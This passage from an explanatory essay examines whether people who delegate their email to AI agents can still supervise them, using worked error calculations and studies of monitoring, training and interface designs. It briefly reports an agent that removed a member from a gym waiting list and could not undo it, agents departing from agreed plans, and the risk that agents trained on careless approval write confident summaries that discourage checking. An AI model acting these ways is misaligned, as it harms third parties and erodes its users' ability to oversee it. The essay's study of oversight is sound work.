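Researchers could adapt the experiment with the added word to compare people who delegate their mail with people who answer it themselves. They would copy each participant's sent mail from three weeks earlier, change a few dates or promises in the copy, and ask the participant to find the changes.

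### Fifty errors a year

Without such a study, the size of the effect is a guess, but a calculation with invented values can show what it depends on. Once a reply has gone out, checking it and recognising the mistake are not enough, because the translator also needs time to put it right:

chance of catching an error = chance of looking × chance of recognising it × chance that time remains

For simplicity, suppose the agent makes 50 errors a year instead of 48. An informed translator looks at half of the replies that contain errors and recognises 80 per cent of the errors she looks at, 90 per cent of them in time. She therefore catches 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36 per cent, of the errors. That is 18 errors a year, and she misses the other 32 or finds them too late. The 80 per cent is generous, since in experiments people checking drafts and other work by AI caught only about a third to a half of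 the errors.

If a translator who is out of touch looks at 20 per cent and recognises 40 per cent, her chance of catching an error is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 7.2 per cent. Out of 50 errors, she catches three or four and misses about 46.

Now suppose a new agent is ten times as accurate.

| Translator | Agent's errors per year | Errors she catches | Errors that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 50 | 18 | 32 |
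| Out of touch | 50 | 3.6 | 46.4 |
| Informed | 5 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Out of touch | 5 | 0.4 | 4.6 |

The out-of-touch translator supervises the new agent very poorly, catching about one error every three years and missing about five a year. But the informed translator with the old agent misses 32 a year, so worse supervision can still leave far fewer errors uncaught when the agent makes fewer mistakes.

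The new agent would make up for the translator's loss of awareness if it made 34 errors a year instead of 50, which is much less than a tenfold improvement. This is enough because she missed most of the errors even when she was informed. If she stopped catching any, the number she missed would rise from 32 to 50. For someone who had been catching 90 per cent, it would rise from 5 to 50, and the agent would have to improve tenfold to make up for it.

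The calculation leaves out mistakes that clients report, which would mostly be wrong facts. It also gives both translators the same chance of being in time to correct a mistake they find, although someone who is out of touch probably finds mistakes later. If she discovers most of them only when an invoice falls due or a client complains, she might be in time to correct only 30 per cent. Her chance of catching a mistake in time then falls to 2.4 per cent, or about one mistake a year.

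How long a person has to correct a mistake depends on the mistake. She can go back to thirty days on the client's next invoice, but she can't make a stranger forget her address. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a gym's waiting list while exploring the booking system. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the member's place.

### When one error outweighs the rest

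The number of uncaught errors is a poor measure of harm if one error can do more harm than all the others together. Suppose that, if nobody catches them, 49 of the old agent's 50 errors each take ten minutes to sort out and the other loses the translator a client and 60 hours. The informed translator can then expect to lose about 44 hours a year to the old agent's uncaught errors.

If the new agent makes every kind of error a tenth as often, the serious one happens only once in ten years. The out-of-touch translator loses an average of about six hours a year and is much better off. But if the new agent still makes the serious error every year, along with four small ones, she loses about 56 hours a year, even though the number of uncaught errors has fallen from 32 to about five.

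The second case is plausible because some errors come from missing information, not from poor reading or reasoning. A better agent will confuse fewer dates and order numbers, but it will still lack information about the museum's phone call. The remaining mistakes may mostly depend on things only the translator knows.

There is some evidence that the mix of failures changes over time. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues analysed, the share of reported failures in which agents departed from instructions or agreed plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent between January 2025 and June 2026, while the share involving wasted time and resources or stopping too early rose. These are shares of complaints rather than error rates, and Mittal and colleagues suggest that people may have started delegating larger jobs. Still, the shift suggests that a tenfold improvement is unlikely to affect every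 kind of error equally.

In the second case, nearly all the benefit of staying informed comes from catching the serious error. If the translator's chance of catching an error rises from 7.2 to 36 per cent, she saves an average of about 17 hours a year on the serious error and about 12 minutes on the four small ones combined.

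## What helps a person stay able to supervise?

In the last example, keeping up with her affairs saved the translator about 17 hours a year, because it made her more likely to catch one serious error. She could use some of those hours to keep up and still save time overall. Researchers have proposed many ways to help people keep up, but they have tested few of them on messages. Most of the other evidence comes from simulators, and some proposals are supported only by argument.

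### Taking the work back for a while

The translator could answer some of the routine mail herself. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this idea in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). They used a flight simulation like the one in the complacency experiments, with a computer managing the engines, and ran it for three half-hour sessions.

In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session and then handed it back to the computer. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly did so. In the control groups, the computer kept the task throughout. All the groups caught few of the computer's failures in the first 40 minutes. Both groups that did the task manually caught significantly more afterward.

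Ten minutes of manual work is a small demand, but the experiment ran for only 40 minutes afterward, so it can't show whether the benefit would last until the next day. The manual work was also good practice for monitoring, because both involve watching the same instruments. Answering a client and checking a draft are less similar, but answering teaches the translator something about her affairs, which ten minutes with an engine display could not do.

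Suppose she takes 90 seconds to read and answer a routine message, so her 40 daily messages take an hour. Ten minutes in 90 is one ninth of the time, and one ninth of her 200 weekly messages is about 22, which would take her 33 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular work without AI, mainly to preserve the expertise people need to judge an agent's output.

### Meeting failures in training

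People may supervise better once they have seen the automation fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, a computerised aid raised the alarm and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, and for half of them it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

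In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80 per cent overlooked this fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced missed faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training.

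The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students followed it. Students whose training had included faults the aid missed did no better than the rest. In an earlier experiment, people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but paid no more attention to faults the aid might have missed.

An agent can fail to pass on a message, which is like a missed alarm, or write a wrong reply, which is like a wrong diagnosis. A translator who has caught several wrong dates may therefore read drafts more carefully but still never look for missed messages in the folder where the agent files newsletters.

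Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulation with 88 students. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 students who had never seen it fail, nine followed this diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen a wrong one at the start. Whether the aid had given five or 20 correct diagnoses just before made no significant difference. That is encouraging, although the translator may see 199 correct replies between errors, over a week.

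Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to reject it, but most of the five seem to have looked at the information without taking it in. The students had practised finding faults without the aid for about four hours and passed a test, so they knew how to recognise a wrong diagnosis. Experience of failure can make people check more, but it doesn't give them knowledge they lack.

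### Planting errors in real mail

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person catches them. An employer could give people who start to miss these errors a break, different work or more training. The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment with programmers was also a planted error, but the researchers used it to measure attention, not to improve it.

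Planted errors would let the translator estimate what share of the agent's errors she catches. She can't work this out from the agent's own errors because she doesn't find out about most of the ones she misses. With two planted errors a week, she would have 24 results after 12 weeks, but her estimate would still be rough. If she had caught eight, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 18 and 53 per cent.

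A planted error could reach a client. The mail program would have to hold back any test reply she approved, and a fault in the program could send the client a promise that was meant only as a test. A planted error could also stay in her memory. In the experiments by Risko and colleagues, many students later remembered an added word as one they had heard, so she might remember a false Wednesday deadline as real unless the program corrected it at once. She might also start to assume that any strange draft is a test and that the program will stop it.

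In a company, planted errors would be a form of surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to judge staff, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. A reviewer might learn to spot planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones.

Practising on copies of old mail, perhaps for 20 minutes a month, would be safer for her. The set should include both wrong replies and messages the agent failed to pass on, because practice with one kind of failure may not help with the other. An AI could easily change dates in old replies, but it couldn't create a conflict with a phone call it has no record of, so the practice would mostly train her attention.

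### Deciding before the agent writes

The translator could also make the decisions and let the agent word the replies. Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025) built a program called ResQ, described in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, that turns an incoming email into short questions. It might ask whether the user is willing to take on a task, offer "yes" and "no" as answers, and highlight the relevant sentence in the email. It then drafts a reply from the user's answers.

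Twelve people in Japan each answered six emails with ResQ, six by writing their own instructions for an AI and six without AI. With ResQ, they wrote fastest, reported the lowest workload and found it easiest to understand what the sender wanted. Other people rated how well the replies met the sender's requests, giving an average of 5.9 out of 7 to those written with ResQ and 5.2 to those written without AI.

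Eight people then used ResQ with their own Gmail accounts for five days. One said she had sometimes missed a request when an email contained several, and that ResQ's questions helped. ResQ may therefore reduce one kind of error of omission, leaving a request unanswered.

But people felt less in control of their replies with ResQ. One student in the Gmail trial, who had answered 17 emails with it, sometimes couldn't remember what she and her professor had discussed by email when he or she later asked about it, and this made her anxious. This is one person's account, but it fits the research on the generation effect, because choosing "yes" from a list is closer to reading an answer than to producing one. A participant in the first experiment also said that ResQ saved him the time of reading the other person's message.

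The experiment left out emails that people could answer with a single word or phrase, so it provides little evidence about messages like the one confirming that the brochure had arrived. Answering questions about such a message might take longer than answering the message itself.

A larger experiment came closer to the problem of the museum's phone call. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *Content-Driven Local Response*, had 126 people answer nine emails each on their phones. For each email, participants read a briefing the AI did not have. One email, for example, invited them to a school reunion, and its briefing said they weren't available on a certain date.

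They wrote three replies by hand and had an AI write three, usually after telling it what they wanted to say. For the other three, they could tap individual sentences in the email and answer them there, in their own words or with an AI suggestion. They could then have the AI turn their answers into a full reply.

| How people replied | Average time per reply | Replies that missed a key fact from the briefing |
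|---|---|---|
| By hand | 3.20 minutes | 13% |
| Sentence by sentence, with optional AI help | 2.95 minutes | 23% |
| Having the AI write the whole reply | 2.03 minutes | 18% |

With either kind of AI help, people could also have the AI write a full reply without telling it anything, which is very close to draft-and-approve. They did this for 83 replies, and 49 per cent of those missed a key fact.

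Of the three ways of replying, answering sentence by sentence produced replies that missed the most facts, even though it kept the email in view and let people choose what to answer. People usually answered a sentence by accepting a suggestion, and the AI had written most of those suggestions before they typed anything. Having options to choose from evidently didn't make people think of what they knew, and putting their own answer into words seems to have helped more.

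The 49 per cent doesn't isolate the effect of giving the AI no input, because participants chose when to give none and may have been careless in other ways too. Zindulka and colleagues also used a small language model from 2024. A better model would write better replies, but it would still lack the information in the briefing. Participants could reopen the briefing at any time, whereas the translator has to remember the museum's call.

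Mitchell and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which people record their own decision before they see the agent's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes a person think at the moment of deciding. It is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to agree with a suggestion because one saw it first. Another is to ask, before approving something, what assumption the approval rests on.

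For the rush job, the agent would show the translator only the client's request and ask for her answer. She would have to decide whether Tuesday worked without seeing a draft that said "Tuesday is fine". This would prevent the wrong reply only if she remembered the museum's call.

People may dislike forcing functions. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much over systems that discourage it. ResQ's users were happy to answer questions, but ResQ made their work easier, while a forcing function makes it harder. Spending ten extra seconds deciding on every routine reply would take the translator 33 minutes a week, and she would probably soon answer the easy ones without thinking.

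### When a good overview replaces checking

An agent could also show its principal the state of all her correspondence on one screen. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system like this for organising a university seminar series by email. Its agent invites speakers, reminds those who don't answer and assigns them dates. A dashboard shows who has replied, which dates are still open and the full message history.

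The organiser also gives the agent plain-language policies, such as how many reminders to send before giving up. If a message falls outside them, the agent stops and asks. For example, a speaker might want to give her talk by video call. If the organiser allows it, the agent adds a rule and doesn't ask the next time. This saves time, but the organiser may not notice when a second speaker asks for the same thing.

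Ten people used the system for about an hour on each of two days, with an AI playing the speakers. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8. Their comfort with letting it also send them rose from about 3 to 4.3.

One participant compared the agent's work with the message history and found that they matched. The next day, this participant planned to "spend less time checking the email replies" individually and look at the history instead. That could be sensible, because the history shows the actual messages in context. But Long and colleagues did not test whether participants could find errors or knew where things stood, so their study can't show whether this person would have missed more. The display with the green ticks, described earlier, seems to have raised people's confidence without making them better at catching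 errors.

Another participant had begun to skim because they relied on the agent to raise anything it was unsure about. Such warnings can help. One person skimmed a speaker's reply and thought the matter was settled, until the agent pointed out that it wasn't. In a separate test with 100 prepared messages, the agent correctly judged whether its policies covered the message 93 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would misjudge 14 of the translator's 200 routine messages a week. Some of these mistakes would only produce an unnecessary question, but others would let through a message she should have seen.

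Even perfect judgement of this kind would not have prevented the rush job, because a policy of accepting work on free days fully covers the client's request.

Two organisers also used DoubleAgents for three real events, over four to 12 days. They approved every action, and one liked seeing the current status without searching his inbox. Before each could start, they spent more than two hours rehearsing with simulated speakers and correcting the policies. That much preparation is reasonable for a seminar series, but the translator's mail covers many unrelated jobs, and she would need policies for all of them.

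### Approving only what matters

The translator could approve only the replies that involve money, promises, private facts or new contacts, and let the agent send the rest. Some products, such as AgentMail's, already hold back some of these replies. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such limits because a person's attention is scarce. They also suggest letting software check whatever doesn't require judgement and showing related actions together. If the translator saw all of next week's new promises in one list, she would be more likely to notice two jobs that need the same day.

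In the earlier calculation, reading only the replies that accept work or agree to dates took 11 hours a year, and she was assumed to catch 60 per cent of the errors. If she caught only a third, as the physicians did, she would save about 30 hours instead of 54, which is still well above the 11 hours spent reading.

Sorting replies would still miss the print date in the brochure message, and it doesn't help with a message the agent never answered or passed on.

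The people who used DoubleAgents cared about uncertainty as well as consequences. They grew more comfortable letting the agent send invitations without approval, but not requests for clarification. One explained that clarifications usually fell outside the plan. The translator needs the agent to sort messages by both uncertainty and consequences. The rush job is an ordinary request that raises no doubts, so the agent would hold back the reply only because it contains a promise.

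### Who should make supervision possible?

These remedies require a lot from the person supervising. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, that companies expect users to prevent failures without giving them the means to do it. They studied biologists and computer scientists testing agents on laboratory tasks, and conclude that people can supervise an agent only if they know what it can do, see what it is doing, can control it and can step in in time.

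Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents to make it easier to trace a result back to the steps that produced it, and to set limits before the agent starts. They want organisations that use agents to give supervisors enough time, training and authority, and to insist on access to the records when something goes wrong. These demands are sensible but mainly concern knowledge of the agent, and the translator also needs to know what is happening in her own week to catch the Tuesday mistake.

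She works for herself, so no employer will set aside the time for her. Some measures Mitchell and colleagues recommend for organisations would not suit her anyway. For example, they suggest sharing supervision among several people so that nobody gets too tired. A rested colleague might read her drafts more carefully, but wouldn't know about the museum's call.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that poor supervision could make agents harder to supervise, though they have not shown that this happens. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions to them. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, developers may end up training agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make users even less careful.

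They answer three objections to their view that using agents erodes people's ability to supervise them. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues gives the objection some support, because students who had missed one failure did much better at the next. But those students could have noticed the first failure from the instruments, while the translator may never learn that her agent has failed.

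The second objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that an explanation can be wrong or anchor the reader's judgment, and that no display can make up for an exhausted reviewer.

Some people expect supervision to become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what their users want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has built such a system, and that training on people's approval won't produce one if people approve carelessly. For email, that expectation is more reasonable than they allow, because a much more accurate agent can more than make up for a less attentive user, provided it also makes fewer serious errors.

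### The translator's week

Only some of these remedies have evidence from messages, and little of that evidence concerns catching errors.

| Remedy | Where researchers tested it | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the work back for a while | Flight simulation | People caught more failures |
| Meeting failures in training | Spacecraft simulation | People caught more failures of the same kind |
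| Planting errors | Programming, only to measure attention | Unknown |
| Answering questions before the draft | Email | One user reported missing fewer requests |
| Answering sentence by sentence | Email | Replies missed more facts than those written by hand |
| Telling the AI what to say | Email | Replies missed fewer facts, but people chose when to do it |
| Dashboard and policies | Email, mostly simulated | Unknown |
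| Approving only what matters | None of these studies | Unknown; the benefit is a calculation |

The easiest remedy, which the table omits, is for the translator to give the agent the facts it lacks. If she moves the catalogue to Tuesday in her calendar as soon as the museum calls, the agent will see that the day is taken and won't accept the rush job. This takes less than a minute and prevents the error, so she doesn't have to catch it. But she will sometimes forget to update the calendar.

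She could add the best-supported measures. For replies that involve money, promises, private facts or new contacts, she would read the incoming message and type her decision before the agent writes anything. If there were 40 of these a week and each took her 30 seconds, this would take 20 minutes a week. She would also answer ten of the other routine messages herself and practise on old mail once a month.

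| Measure | Minutes per week | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Recording calls and spoken promises | 5 | 4 |
| Deciding before the draft on 40 replies | 20 | 16 |
| Answering ten other messages herself | 15 | 12 |
| Practising on old mail | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 36 |

Delegating all her routine mail would save her five hours a week. These measures reduce that saving by 15 per cent, to four and a quarter hours. Reading the finished drafts of the 40 replies would take another 13 minutes.

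Suppose, as in the earlier example, that serious errors would otherwise take up 60 hours of her time a year. Recording calls and deciding first together take 20 hours a year, so they must prevent a third of that loss to be worthwhile. In the phone experiment, replies written by hand missed a key fact 13 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for those the AI wrote without input. If deciding first helped her that much, it would prevent almost three quarters of such errors. If she remembered the relevant fact only half the time, it would prevent about 37 per cent, and the two measures would save her only slightly more time than they take.

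The other two measures take 16 hours a year, and the evidence for them comes from simulators. Of the two, answering some mail herself seems the better use of her time, because it also gives her some of the knowledge she needs to make decisions. If she loses only ten hours a year to serious errors, she should keep her calendar up to date and skip the rest.
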